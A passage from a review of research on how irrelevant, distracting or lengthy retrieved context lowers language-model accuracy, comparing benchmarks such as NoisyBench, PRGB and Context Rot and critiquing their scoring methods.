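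That is far below the 8 to 19 points in the 2024 experiment. Better models are one likely reason, and the choice of documents is another. Luo and colleagues required their documents to share a subject with the source without suggesting a wrong answer. If the document is a second annual report from the same industry, a reader can tell from its title page that it concerns another company, but a 100-word excerpt without the title page is easier to confuse with the evidence.

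The effects are larger in experiments that control similarity more tightly. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026), accuracy on an analogy task was 52.3% with low-similarity distractors and 21.0% with high-similarity ones. On mathematics problems, the figures were 87.8% and 79.7%. The models included Qwen3 versions with 4 to 14 billion parameters and Gemma3-12B, all from 2025. The number of distractors mattered less on the mathematics problems until it became large. For three of the four models, accuracy changed by at most 2.5 points between one distractor and 20, but two of those three dropped by more than 10 points at 50.

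Lee and colleagues likewise found that accuracy fell as distractors became more similar to the question. Distractors may do harm only above some threshold of similarity. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), distractors with a clearly different label did no harm in any quantity tested, while a single easily confused distractor among fifty cut accuracy by about a third.

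Random text therefore does less harm than related text in nearly every study design, although the difference ranges from zero to more than 30 points. The difference depends less on the broad topic than on whether the model could mistake something in the passage for what the question asks.

### Length without distraction

Random documents still contain names, dates and claims, so adding them doesn't isolate the effect of length. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) isolated it by starting with problems that a model could solve in a short prompt and inserting filler between the evidence and the question. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word. If the model can recite a problem exactly but fails to solve it, the failure is unlikely to come from losing track of the text.

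In prompts padded to 30,000 tokens with essays by the programmer Paul Graham, Llama-3.1-8B (2024) recited 970 of 1,000 exam problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering the same problems was 24.2% lower than in short prompts. The researchers then replaced the essays with blank spaces. One problem defined x1 as 100, x2 as equal to x1, and x3 as x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model correctly wrote that x2 equals 100, but three steps later it wrote that x3 could not be determined because the value of x2 was missing.

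The distance between the evidence and the question does not fully explain the drop in accuracy. When the spaces came first and the evidence was right before the question, accuracy still dropped by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral-7B, another open model from 2024.

The most extreme version masked the filler. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens, and masking excludes chosen tokens from it. The model then processes only the evidence and the question, but the masked tokens still take up positions, so the evidence and the question are numbered as if they were far apart. The table shows accuracy without filler and the change in percentage points with 30,000 masked tokens.

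| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, no filler | Change | Mistral-7B, no filler | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 listed numbers | 97.0% | −50.0 | 66.0% | −34.0 |
| Mathematics word problems | 86.1% | −19.6 | 64.5% | −15.1 |
| Exam questions | 62.8% | −21.1 | 53.8% | −11.8 |
| Writing code | 57.3% | −50.0 | 34.8% | −7.9 |

Larger commercial models of the time, which were tested only with spaces, lost much less. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o (2024) lost 7.0 points on the word problems and 1.0 on the exam questions. Gemini 2.0 lost 3.9 points on the exam questions but gained 6.2 on the word problems. The published figures for Claude include a fall of 67.6 points on the exam questions, but Claude's rows for two unrelated tasks are identical. At least one of them is probably a copying error, so the Claude results are best left aside.

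Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, challenged the use of masking to measure the effect of length. Liu repeated the test on exam questions with Qwen2.5-7B (2024) and found losses of 11 to 18 points, similar to those of Du and colleagues. But in a simpler task, the same filler did harm only when it was masked. The prompt contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to complete the code at the end. In prompts of 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B was 96% to 99% accurate when the filler was visible, whether it consisted of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. When the same filler was masked, accuracy fell to between 48% and 54%. Masking leaves a long gap in the positions, which never occurs in training, and the gap itself seems to do damage.

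Blank spaces also lower accuracy. On exam questions, the same model scored 59.1% without filler. With about 4,000 tokens of filler, it scored 57.5% if the filler was visible neutral text, 53.9% if it was masked, and 36.0% if it consisted of spaces. Du and colleagues chose spaces as the least distracting filler, but they were by far the most harmful for this model. Search results consist of ordinary text, so the 1.6-point loss with visible text is the most relevant figure for a retrieval system. However, it comes from one small model, and Liu did not test visible neutral text on exam questions beyond that length.

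The "competition" in Liu's title covers both irrelevant and contradictory statements. When the filler consisted of other statements in the same form as the evidence, accuracy in prompts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens fell to between 11% and 21%. Some of these statements gave codes for other nouns, which made them irrelevant. Others contradicted the evidence by giving the river a different code, and nothing in the prompt indicated which code was right. The longest prompts contained about 50 of these contradictory statements on average, so a model choosing among the codes at random would be right about 2% of the time. In short prompts with no contradictory statements about the river, all five models scored between 97% and 100%. The drop in accuracy therefore came from the contradictory statements, and the irrelevant ones had almost no effect.

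The start of an irrelevant text may distract a model more than the rest. Kukreja and colleagues placed between 1 and 300 tokens of irrelevant text before a short factual query and measured how far this lowered the model's internal score for the correct answer. The score stopped falling at about 50 tokens, roughly two sentences. This suggests that leaving out irrelevant passages would help, but shortening them from 300 tokens to 100 would achieve little.

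### Long prompts in larger models

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3. Chroma develops a database for retrieval systems, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that long, unfiltered prompts work badly. It published its code but reported most results as charts without exact figures.

In the main experiment, the model had to find one sentence in a long text made up of essays or academic papers. The researchers tested eight text lengths and 11 positions for the sentence. Accuracy declined with length in all models, and it declined faster when the sentence and the question were less similar in wording and meaning. At short lengths the better models found even the less similar sentences, so the question was not too hard for them. The result qualifies Liu's finding that length does not reduce accuracy in a lookup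 task, because Liu's question repeated the wording of the evidence exactly.

Chroma also added distractors, sentences that nearly answered the question. The question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the correct answer was to write every week. One distractor gave a professor's advice, another the classmate's worst advice, and a third the advice of a classmate in high school. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the loss grew as the text got longer. A sentence that a model can dismiss in a short prompt may therefore mislead it in a long one. The Claude models tended to abstain when distractors were present, and the GPT models gave the most confident wrong answers.

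Surprisingly, all 18 models did better when the sentences in the surrounding essays were shuffled than when the essays were intact. Chroma offers no firm explanation, but the result fits the other evidence that meaningless text is easier to ignore than coherent text.

A second experiment, closer to ordinary use, tested models on 306 questions about long histories of conversations with an assistant. The full histories averaged about 113,000 tokens, and versions with only the relevant parts averaged about 300. Every model did much better on the short versions. Allowing the models to reason before answering raised their scores on both versions, but a gap remained. Because the full histories add length, irrelevant material and some near-answers, the gap reflects their combined effect, not the effect of length alone.

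Few results exist for 2026 models, and most show smaller losses. The pseudo-words in the test by Zhang and colleagues lowered GPT-5.4's overall accuracy by only about 2 points. In *MUDDLE*, adding four random documents tripled the length of the typical prompt and lowered the three models' scores by 1.5 to 3.7 points.

*GraphNIAH* (2026) used much longer prompts, with reasoning problems about networks hidden in up to 922,000 tokens. GPT-5.6-Luna scored between 38% and 44% at every length. Gemini-3.8-Flash fell from 71% at 200,000 tokens to 60% at 922,000, but the change was not statistically significant. The type of filler, such as essays, code or Wikipedia text, had no obvious effect. Since even an 11-point fall was not significant, the test could miss a sizeable loss. The comparison also starts at 200,000 tokens, so it would not detect any loss that had already occurred in shorter prompts.

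## Tests with passages returned by real search systems

Experiments with constructed passages can overstate or understate the harm from irrelevant passages. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, note that real systems mostly search credible sources such as Wikipedia, which aren't written to mislead. Tests built on deliberately misleading text may therefore overstate the harm. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, argue that tests that hide one fact among random text can understate it, because real search results resemble the question and are harder to dismiss.

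Using real search results solves this problem but gives researchers less control. A search may return several passages with the answer, or none, and most of the passages are unlabelled. Retrieving more passages simultaneously raises the chance that the answer is present, lengthens the prompt and adds irrelevant text.

### Search results with a fixed share of noise

Chen and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on six models from 2022 and 2023. They based the questions on recent news so that the models could not have memorised the answers. ChatGPT turned each article into a question and answer, and people checked the results. For each question, the researchers fetched ten web pages through Google, cut them into chunks of up to 300 tokens and kept the 30 chunks that a dense retriever scored highest. They sorted these chunks by whether each contained the answer. The test has 600 questions,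 half in English and half in Chinese.

Each prompt held five documents. The noise ratio is the share that don't contain the answer, so at a ratio of 0.8, four are irrelevant and one contains the answer. The table gives accuracy on the English questions.

| Model | Ratio 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 96.3% | 94.7% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |
| Qwen-7B | 94.3% | 91.7% | 91.0% | 87.7% | 73.7% |
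| ChatGLM-6B | 93.7% | 90.7% | 89.3% | 84.7% | 70.7% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 91.3% | 89.7% | 83.0% | 77.3% | 57.3% |
| Vicuna-7B | 87.7% | 83.3% | 86.0% | 82.3% | 60.3% |
| BELLE-7B | 83.3% | 81.0% | 79.0% | 71.3% | 64.7% |

ChatGPT lost 6 points between a ratio of 0 and 0.6, then another 14 at 0.8. Distraction may not explain all of that last drop. The total stays at five documents, so going from 0.6 to 0.8 replaces one of the two documents containing the answer with an irrelevant one. A model that overlooks the answer in the only remaining document that has it cannot find it in another.

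Chen and colleagues traced the typical errors to three causes, with examples from ChatGLM2-6B:

- *Distant information.* Asked whom Iga Świątek beat to win the 2022 Qatar Open, the model named Ons Jabeur, her opponent in the US Open final. The right document mentioned the Qatar Open only at the start, far from the name Anett Kontaveit.
- *Uncertain evidence.* Asked for the name of Apple's headset, the model answered "Apple Reality Pro", a journalist's prediction from before the launch, although another document gave the real name, Vision Pro.
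- *Confused concepts.* Asked for Tesla's revenue in the first quarter of 2022, the model gave the revenue from cars alone, $16.86 billion instead of $18.76 billion.

Noise lowered accuracy more on questions that needed two facts. ChatGPT's accuracy on these fell from 55% with no noise to 34% at a noise ratio of 0.4, but fell only 2 points on the simple questions over the same range. When none of the documents held the answer, the models usually failed to decline as instructed. ChatGPT had the highest refusal rate on the English questions, at 45%, even when refusals in any wording counted.

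### Changing the answer to rule out memory

Questions about news no longer test whether a model reads the passages once it has learned the news in training. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *PRGB Benchmark* by changing the facts. They had GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-Max write documents with a placeholder for the answer, then filled it with different values of the same type, such as several dates. An answer counts as correct only if it gives the value in the document, and a model's score is its average over three values. Because the documents are constructed, the benchmark does not test models on real search results.

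The irrelevant documents come in three grades. Weak noise is about an unrelated subject, moderate noise is about another item in the same category as the question's subject, and hard noise is about that category in general. Tan and colleagues varied the mix of grades while keeping the number of irrelevant documents constant. The table shows accuracy for two Qwen2.5 models from 2024 on questions that ask for one stated fact.

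| Weak : moderate : hard | 7B, English | 72B, English | 7B, Chinese | 72B, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 : 0 : 0 | 89.0% | 89.1% | 95.3% | 95.6% |
| 3 : 2 : 0 | 83.7% | 88.2% | 84.5% | 93.7% |
| 1 : 4 : 0 | 85.1% | 87.6% | 83.9% | 94.2% |
| 1 : 3 : 1 | 84.7% | 87.4% | 80.8% | 92.9% |

With only weak noise, the two models scored equally well. With closer noise, the 7B model lost 4 points in English and over 14 in Chinese, while the 72B model lost less than 3 in either language. Since the models could not answer from memory, the larger model's advantage here must come from how it handles the documents.

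The models' scores also depend on how they phrase their answers. In the main English test, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) scored 94.9% on these questions, while GPT-4o (2024) scored 81.6%, slightly below Qwen2.5-7B. Tan and colleagues found that the GPT-4 models often shortened a full date to month and year, and lost points for it even when they had found the right document.

Changing the facts stops a model from getting credit for memorized answers, but a model that has memorized the true date may still give it instead of the substituted one. Some substitutions are also absurd. One noise document dates a performance by Bobby McFerrin, a living American singer, to 1783, and GPT-4o gave that date when asked about Mozart's own performance.

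### Three criteria for using search results safely

Cao and colleagues returned to ordinary search results and asked whether a system could rely on them without careful tuning. They set three criteria:

- Answers with retrieval should be at least as good as answers without it.
- More passages should not make an answer worse.
- The order of the passages should not matter.

Let f(q, k, o) be the quality of the answer to question q with k passages in order o, where 1 is right and 0 is wrong, and let f(q, 0) be the quality without passages. Each criterion then becomes a score between 0 and 1.

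No-degradation rate = share of all (q, k, o) with f(q, k, o) ≥ f(q, 0)

Size robustness = share of all (q, k, o) with f(q, k, o) ≥ f(q, j, o) for every tested size j < k

Order robustness = average over all (q, k) of 1 − 2σ

Size robustness leaves out the smallest k because there is no smaller k to compare it with. In the last formula, σ is the standard deviation of f across the passage orders. With three orders and answers scored as right or wrong, any disagreement gives σ = 0.47 and a score of about 0.06. An order robustness of 90% therefore means that reordering the passages changed the result in roughly 11% of cases.

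The test used 1,500 questions, 500 each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several passages) and ASQA (ambiguous questions with several answers). Cao and colleagues retrieved 5 to 100 Wikipedia passages with each of two search systems, the standard keyword method BM25 and a dense retriever. They gave the passages to 11 models in the original order, in reverse order and in shuffled order. Ten of the models were from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four Llama 3 models, two from Mistral and two from Cohere. The other was o3-mini, from 2025. Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, graded the answers.

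All 11 models scored above 80% on every criterion, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. For most models, average accuracy also rose with the number of passages. Cao and colleagues conclude that operators need not worry much about the number or order of passages.

That conclusion holds better for averages than for individual questions. The table below, with invented numbers, follows 100 questions through three settings.

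| Number of questions | No passages | 5 passages | 25 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Right | Right | Right |
| 10 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 5 | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 15 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 10 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 20 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| **Accuracy** | **55%** | **60%** | **65%** |

Accuracy rises by 5 points at each step. But with 25 passages, the system gets 15 of the 55 questions wrong that it answered correctly with none. The no-degradation rate is 90% with 5 passages and 85% with 25, for an average of 87.5%, and size robustness is 95%. A system that always chose the better of its answers with no passages and with 25 would score 80%.

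The real models showed the same pattern. Retrieval made Mistral Large lose a correct answer on about 14% of the questions. Mistral Large answered more questions correctly than o3-mini without retrieval, but fewer with it. If neither model had lost any correct answers to retrieval, the accuracy of each would have been about 12 points higher. The 14% is close to GPT-4 Turbo's misrepresentation ratio of 15% with Wu's related passages on PopQA. The two figures count different things, but the contrast between fragile models in constructed tests and robust ones in realistic tests comes partly from how the results are presented.

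The 20 questions in the last row also count as robust, because a wrong answer cannot get worse. A model that got everything wrong would score 100% on all three criteria. This helps explain why Llama-3.1-8B looked more robust than Llama-3.1-70B, since the larger model knew more answers and therefore had more correct answers that could become wrong. The models were also prompted never to refuse, so the scores don't measure abstention.

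Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, measured the gain from retrieval for each question on a continuous scale. They scored how closely each answer matched the reference, then took the logarithm of the ratio of the score with retrieval to the score without it. For Falcon3-10B (2024) with BM25, the average gain was positive on all three question sets, but more than 30% of 3,600 HotpotQA questions had a negative gain. Not all of these answers went from right to wrong, since a slight change of wording can also lower the score.

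### Accuracy as passages are added

Jin and colleagues measured how accuracy on Natural Questions changed as they added more retrieved passages. They tested Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024. With e5, a strong dense retriever, accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply or levelled off in every model. With BM25, it generally kept rising or slipped only slightly. The pattern was similar on PopQA. They report these results as curves, without exact figures.

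The better retriever, e5, included a passage with the answer in its top 40 for 90% of the questions, compared with 73% for BM25. At every number of passages, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy was lower than the share of questions with the answer in the retrieved passages, so the model often failed to use an answer that was in the prompt.

A simple breakdown shows how the curve can turn. Let R be the share of questions for which the passages include the answer, a the accuracy on those questions, and b the accuracy on the rest. Then

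accuracy = R × a + (1 − R) × b.

Adding passages raises R but may lower a. In the invented example below, going from 10 to 40 passages lowers a by the same amount for both retrievers.

| Retriever | Passages | R | a | b | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10 | 85% | 80% | 20% | 71.0% |
| Strong | 40 | 90% | 74% | 20% | 68.6% |
| Weak | 10 | 50% | 80% | 20% | 50.0% |
| Weak | 40 | 65% | 74% | 20% | 55.1% |

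The strong retriever has already found most of the answers by the tenth passage, so later passages mainly add distraction and accuracy falls. The weak retriever is still finding answers, so accuracy rises, even though its irrelevant passages do just as much harm. The different curves for e5 and BM25 therefore don't by themselves show that e5's irrelevant passages are more harmful.

*A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) offers a similar explanation for its results. Accuracy peaked at around three documents with ColBERT, a strong retriever, and was still improving at five with BM25. The system in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) put the retrieved passages back in their original document order. Its accuracy peaked much later, rising until the prompt held about 30,000 tokens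 of passages, then levelling off and declining.

Other tests found no such peak. In *LooGLE v2* (2025), whose questions depend on information spread across long documents, accuracy tended to rise as the system retrieved more chunks. Retrieval generally did worse than giving the model the full text, except with documents above 256,000 tokens, which had to be cut to fit. In *SagaScale* (2026), a test on full-length novels, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (both 2025) became less accurate on longer books when given the whole text, but Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) did not.

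Cao's generally rising averages also seem to conflict with Jin's curves. Cao and colleagues averaged results from a strong and a weak retriever, which could hide a decline with one of them. They also let the models use their own knowledge, whereas Jin's prompt told them to answer from the documents. The two studies used different copies of Wikipedia too. Both used Mistral Nemo and Natural Questions, so running that model on that dataset with each study's prompt and retriever would be a direct way to find the cause.

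### Whether better retrievers return more harmful passages

Jin and colleagues compared irrelevant passages from different sources using prompts that each held one gold passage and a varying number of passages without the answer, in random order. The passages without the answer came from e5, Contriever, BM25 or a random draw. Accuracy generally fell as more of them were added, and it fell most with passages from e5, the strongest retriever, and less with those from BM25 or the random draw. On Natural Questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy held up with random passages but not with retrieved ones. Since every prompt contained the answer, differences in how often the retrievers find it cannot explain the result. Similarly, in the distracting-effect scores from 2025, the systems that found more gold passages also returned more passages that were highly distracting.

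As with the distracting effect, unlabelled answers could exaggerate the difference. Jin and colleagues discarded a passage only if it was the gold passage or contained the exact text of the reference answer. One of their example questions is "The south west wind blows across Nigeria between?", and its reference answer is the fragment "Till September". A passage about the Oron people says that the wet season runs from about May to September and that south-west winds bring heavy rain. It nearly answers the question, but Jin and colleagues counted it as irrelevant and labelled it "Not Related". Another passage, retrieved by e5, says that the south-western wind reaches southern Nigeria in February and the north in June, which a model might reasonably give as its answer.

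BM25 returned the Oron passage, so the problem also affects weaker retrievers. But a better retriever should find more unlabelled answers, which would make its "irrelevant" passages look more harmful than they are. Having people or a strong model check the passages would show how much of the gap remains.

### Missing evidence in newer models

For newer models, missing evidence can matter more than distraction. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, used 50 questions that each need two to four facts from a collection of 609 news articles. When the search returned ten chunks, it found at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions, but every needed fact for only 19%.

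The researchers compared this with a prompt that contained every article with a needed fact, plus 20 irrelevant articles, about 241,000 characters in all. The models also had to cite the lines that supported their answers.

| Model (all 2025) | Ten retrieved chunks | All needed articles and 20 irrelevant ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 78% |

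Twenty irrelevant articles thus did far less harm than a search that missed part of the evidence. All three models were still less accurate with retrieval at 200 chunks, when the two prompts were about equally long. Even Gemini 3 Flash correctly answered more than twice as many questions as the 19% with complete evidence, so either some retrieved prompts were sufficient without all the labelled facts or the models guessed well.

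The comparison favours the full articles, since the researchers made sure those articles contained the evidence. A second test removed this advantage by using the same 11 research papers, one with the answer and ten without, in both conditions. GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash all scored higher with the complete papers than with the three best-matching paragraphs. The gaps were 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. With only 38 answerable questions, the smallest gap amounts to about two questions. The models scored lower with the retrieved paragraphs partly because they declined more of the answerable questions, 24% to 40% compared with 13% to 18% with the full papers.

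### Choosing among thousands of documents

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can pick the right document from a whole collection without a search system. The prompt contains 500 to 10,000 documents, up to about a million tokens, and the model is asked for the code of the one that best answers the question. On MS MARCO, a set of web search questions, Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 95.0% of the time with 500 documents and 16.2% of the time with 10,000.

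The larger collections were harder for any method, so prompt length alone does not explain the drop. A small dense retriever, which never processes a long prompt, fell almost as far, from 95.5% to 20.2%. The difficulty came from how the researchers built the collections. For each of 400 questions, they took the gold document and 24 hard negatives that a strong retriever had found. The smaller collections kept all 400 gold documents but only a random sample of the rest, so the number of hard negatives rose from one for every four questions in the 500-document collection to 24 per question in the 10,000-document collection.

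Results on HotpotQA separate the two effects better, because the dense retriever still performed well there. The table compares that retriever with BlockSearch, a language model of the same size that Gollapudi and colleagues trained to pick documents from a prompt.

| Documents in the collection | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retriever | 99.0% | 97.5% | 92.2% | 87.5% | 79.5% |
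| BlockSearch | 97.0% | 95.2% | 64.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% |
| BlockSearch with a shortlist | 98.2% | 98.2% | 91.8% | 86.5% | 78.5% |

BlockSearch was trained with only 256 documents at a time, and its accuracy collapsed on collections that the dense retriever could still handle. In the last row, the model narrows the collection to 256 documents partway through its computation, which restores almost all of the lost accuracy. Both models have only 0.6 billion parameters, so the collapse may not occur in much larger models.

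A language model can also find documents that embeddings miss. On LIMIT, a test that Weller and colleagues designed to expose the limits of embeddings, the best version of BlockSearch chose a correct document out of 10,000 for 13.5% of questions, compared with 2.9% for the dense retriever.

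## Reasoning models and agents given irrelevant material

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, often totaling thousands of tokens, before it answers, and it could use them to check whether a passage is relevant to the question. A search agent, a model that searches repeatedly before it answers, can also send a new query when the results are useless. But both process much more text than a model that answers at once, so irrelevant material has more chances to distract them. In tests from 2025 and 2026, longer reasoning and more searching sometimes reduced wrong answers but did not reliably increase correct ones.

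### From arithmetic problems to NoisyBench

This line of research began in 2023, when Freda Shi and co-workers added an irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic word problems and called the resulting test GSM-IC. Arithmetic suits this kind of test because the extra sentence doesn't change the solution. Kukreja and colleagues cite GSM-IC as evidence that irrelevant material can substantially reduce accuracy.

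Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested reasoning models on problems containing irrelevant material. One problem starts with "You have a cat and a dog" and adds a 46% probability that the cat weighs 325 grams and the dog 148 grams. Accuracy fell as the models reasoned longer on some of the tasks designed to expose this effect, which the researchers call inverse scaling. Accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks stayed high however long the models reasoned.

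Lee and colleagues published NoisyBench, a test covering 11 datasets, in January 2026. Three of the datasets, SealQA, MultihopRAG and Musique, are retrieval tasks. Three test reasoning in logic, mathematics and science. Three concern alignment, including BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. In the last two, from TauBench, the model handles requests from customers of a shop or an airline.

Each of the 2,766 questions appears in four conditions: alone, after random documents, after random chat conversations, and after hard negatives. The added text usually exceeds 12,000 tokens, so even the random conditions make the prompt much longer as well as adding irrelevant material. The hard negatives for the retrieval tasks came with the original datasets, and Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote those for the other tasks.

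The seven models all date from 2025. The table gives their retrieval scores in percent, first with no distractors and then with hard negatives.

| Model | SealQA | MultihopRAG | Musique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.6 → 64.0 | 84.0 → 33.0 | 87.3 → 37.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 64.4 → 59.2 | 77.0 → 31.0 | 82.0 → 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 60.4 → 41.4 | 70.0 → 63.3 | 80.0 → 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 → 37.6 | 77.0 → 72.4 | 85.0 → 64.3 |
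| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 54.4 → 41.5 | 65.0 → 28.0 | 75.0 → 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 52.8 → 31.7 | 75.8 → 29.0 | 70.0 → 16.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 36.0 → 21.1 | 73.0 → 26.0 | 60.0 → 8.1 |

Gemini-2.5-Pro lost about 50 points on MultihopRAG and Musique but less than 2 on SealQA. Random documents lowered its score by at most 3 points on any of the three. But they lowered DeepSeek-R1's score on MultihopRAG to 41.0%, well below its score with hard negatives.

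The MultihopRAG column is odd because five models of very different ability, from an 8-billion-parameter model to Gemini-2.5-Pro, all scored between 26% and 33%, while the other two stayed above 60%. The five may have been capped near 30% because the prompts with hard negatives lacked some of the evidence. Lee and colleagues never state plainly whether the gold passages remained in those prompts. The other two models ran through a different commercial service, so their prompts may have differed. Alternatively, they may have already known more of the answers.

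The paper also reports two very different scores for what its appendix indicates is the same model. On MultihopRAG with hard negatives, Qwen3-30B-A3B scores 28.0% in the main results, but 61.0% before any training in a table of training experiments. The 51-point loss for Gemini-2.5-Pro is therefore weak evidence of distraction until someone repeats the test and confirms that the gold passages are in the prompt.

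### The 80% drop

The paper's abstract reports a fall in performance of up to 80% in state-of-the-art models. The figure comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the weakest of the seven without distractors, and depends heavily on how Lee and colleagues averaged the 11 scores. They used the harmonic mean,

H = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ),

where x₁ to xₙ are the scores. A score close to zero has an enormous reciprocal and can outweigh all the others. With hard negatives, this model's score on the TauBench shop task fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. The reciprocal of 0.8 makes up 72% of the sum in the denominator, so a single task largely determines the result. The harmonic mean falls from 32.4 to 6.3, or by 81%. Without the shop task it falls by 51%.

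A plain average of the same 11 scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of 45%. The next table compares the published percentage drops with those calculated from plain averages.

| Model | Random documents, published | Random documents, plain average | Hard negatives, published | Hard negatives, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 9.0% | 7.5% | 38.3% | 28.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7.6% | 8.2% | 35.4% | 26.1% |
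| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 25.3% | 15.2% | 34.2% | 24.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15.1% | 13.0% | 30.3% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 15.2% | 14.3% | 40.5% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 22.6% | 21.9% | 43.9% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 64.2% | 25.4% | 80.6% | 44.7% |

The plain averages still show a substantial loss, and hard negatives still harm every model more than random documents do. But the models differ less from one another, and the dramatic figures for the smallest DeepSeek model disappear.

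The paper's text supports another headline finding, that random material alone can make models misaligned, with low BBQ scores that the results table lists under hard negatives. With hard negatives, Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 94.0% to 60.5% and DeepSeek-R1 from 93.0% to 33.7%. With random documents, they scored 90.0% and 87.0%.

The scoring method is also unclear. According to the appendix, most scores are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, with k set to 8 by default. A model that guessed at random eight times on each four-option science question would be right at least once on about 90% of them. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 30.0% on those questions without distractors, so the published figures look more like ordinary accuracy.

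### Hard negatives that favour a wrong answer

Lee and colleagues told Gemini-2.5-Pro to write text that would not make a different answer correct. They then filtered the results with two more prompts and discarded 2.7% of the questions. The filtering prompts seem better suited to wrong options in a multiple-choice test than to long documents. One requires the distractor to be of the same type as the correct answer, such as a date if the answer is a date. The other is meant to ensure that the distractor is "factually false", which would let through a passage that argues for a wrong answer.

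In at least one printed example, the added passage favours a wrong answer. A BBQ question mentions two parents, Noor Al-Mutairi and Miguel Aguilar, who refused to sign a school permission slip, and asks who strictly obeys their husband. The correct answer is that there is not enough information. The hard negative adds a story in which, according to the model's reasoning, Noor accepts her husband's view while Miguel decides jointly with his wife. The model chose Noor. That choice may still be unjustified, but the story supplied evidence that the original question lacked.

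The instructions may have pushed models the same way. When a model answered this question without distractors, its reasoning quoted an instruction that "each document advocates for one specific option". A model following this instruction may look for the option each document supports, even when the document is about something else.

The retrieval tasks have the same problem. One SealQA question asks who has won the most Grammy awards for album of the year. The prompt includes an online comment that Taylor Swift holds the record with four wins, and an encyclopedia passage that credits the sound engineer Serban Ghenea with five. The prompt therefore contains the evidence, and the comment is false rather than irrelevant. Other hard negatives fit the definition. In one BBQ example, a question about theft follows a story about a stolen listening device, and the printed part of the story names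 no culprit.

Another weakness of the TauBench results is that the tested model would lose points if the distracting text confused the program playing the customer. In the printed example, that text is in the customer's background and includes remarks about frequent-flyer status and a half-remembered offer of free baggage.

### Irrelevant text can lengthen reasoning or shorten it

Lee and colleagues used the method of Gema and colleagues to study how reasoning length relates to accuracy. They sampled five answers to each question, sorted them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy at each position. Without distractors, longer answers were more accurate on Musique and the shop task but less accurate on BBQ and the logic puzzles. With hard negatives, longer answers were less accurate on every dataset shown.

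Comparing answers to the same question rules out question difficulty as the reason some answers are longer, but it doesn't show that the extra reasoning causes the errors. A model may write more because it has already made a mistake and is trying to recover. In one published failure, a model had to name the highest city in the state where Dell ranks sixth by revenue. It identified Texas, turned to passages about Tennessee, New York and Lake Superior, considered the correct answer, Fort Davis, and then answered Austin. Stopping it at Fort Davis might have produced the correct answer, but stopping it earlier might have led to a different mistake.

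As distractors became more similar to the question, the models wrote more reasoning and their accuracy fell. Lee and colleagues suggest that models reason at length about a similar passage because it might be useful. Their comparison pools random documents, chats and hard negatives, so the most similar group probably consists mainly of hard negatives. This makes it hard to separate the effect of similarity from the effect of text type.

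In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) found the opposite effect with plainly unrelated text. They placed a long extract from Shakespeare's plays before each of 400 olympiad mathematics problems. All five models tested reasoned less and lost accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Change in reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 73.8% | 64.0% | −51% |
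| Qwen3.5-27B (2026) | 74.5% | 67.8% | −43% |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | 72.7% | 67.0% | −32% |
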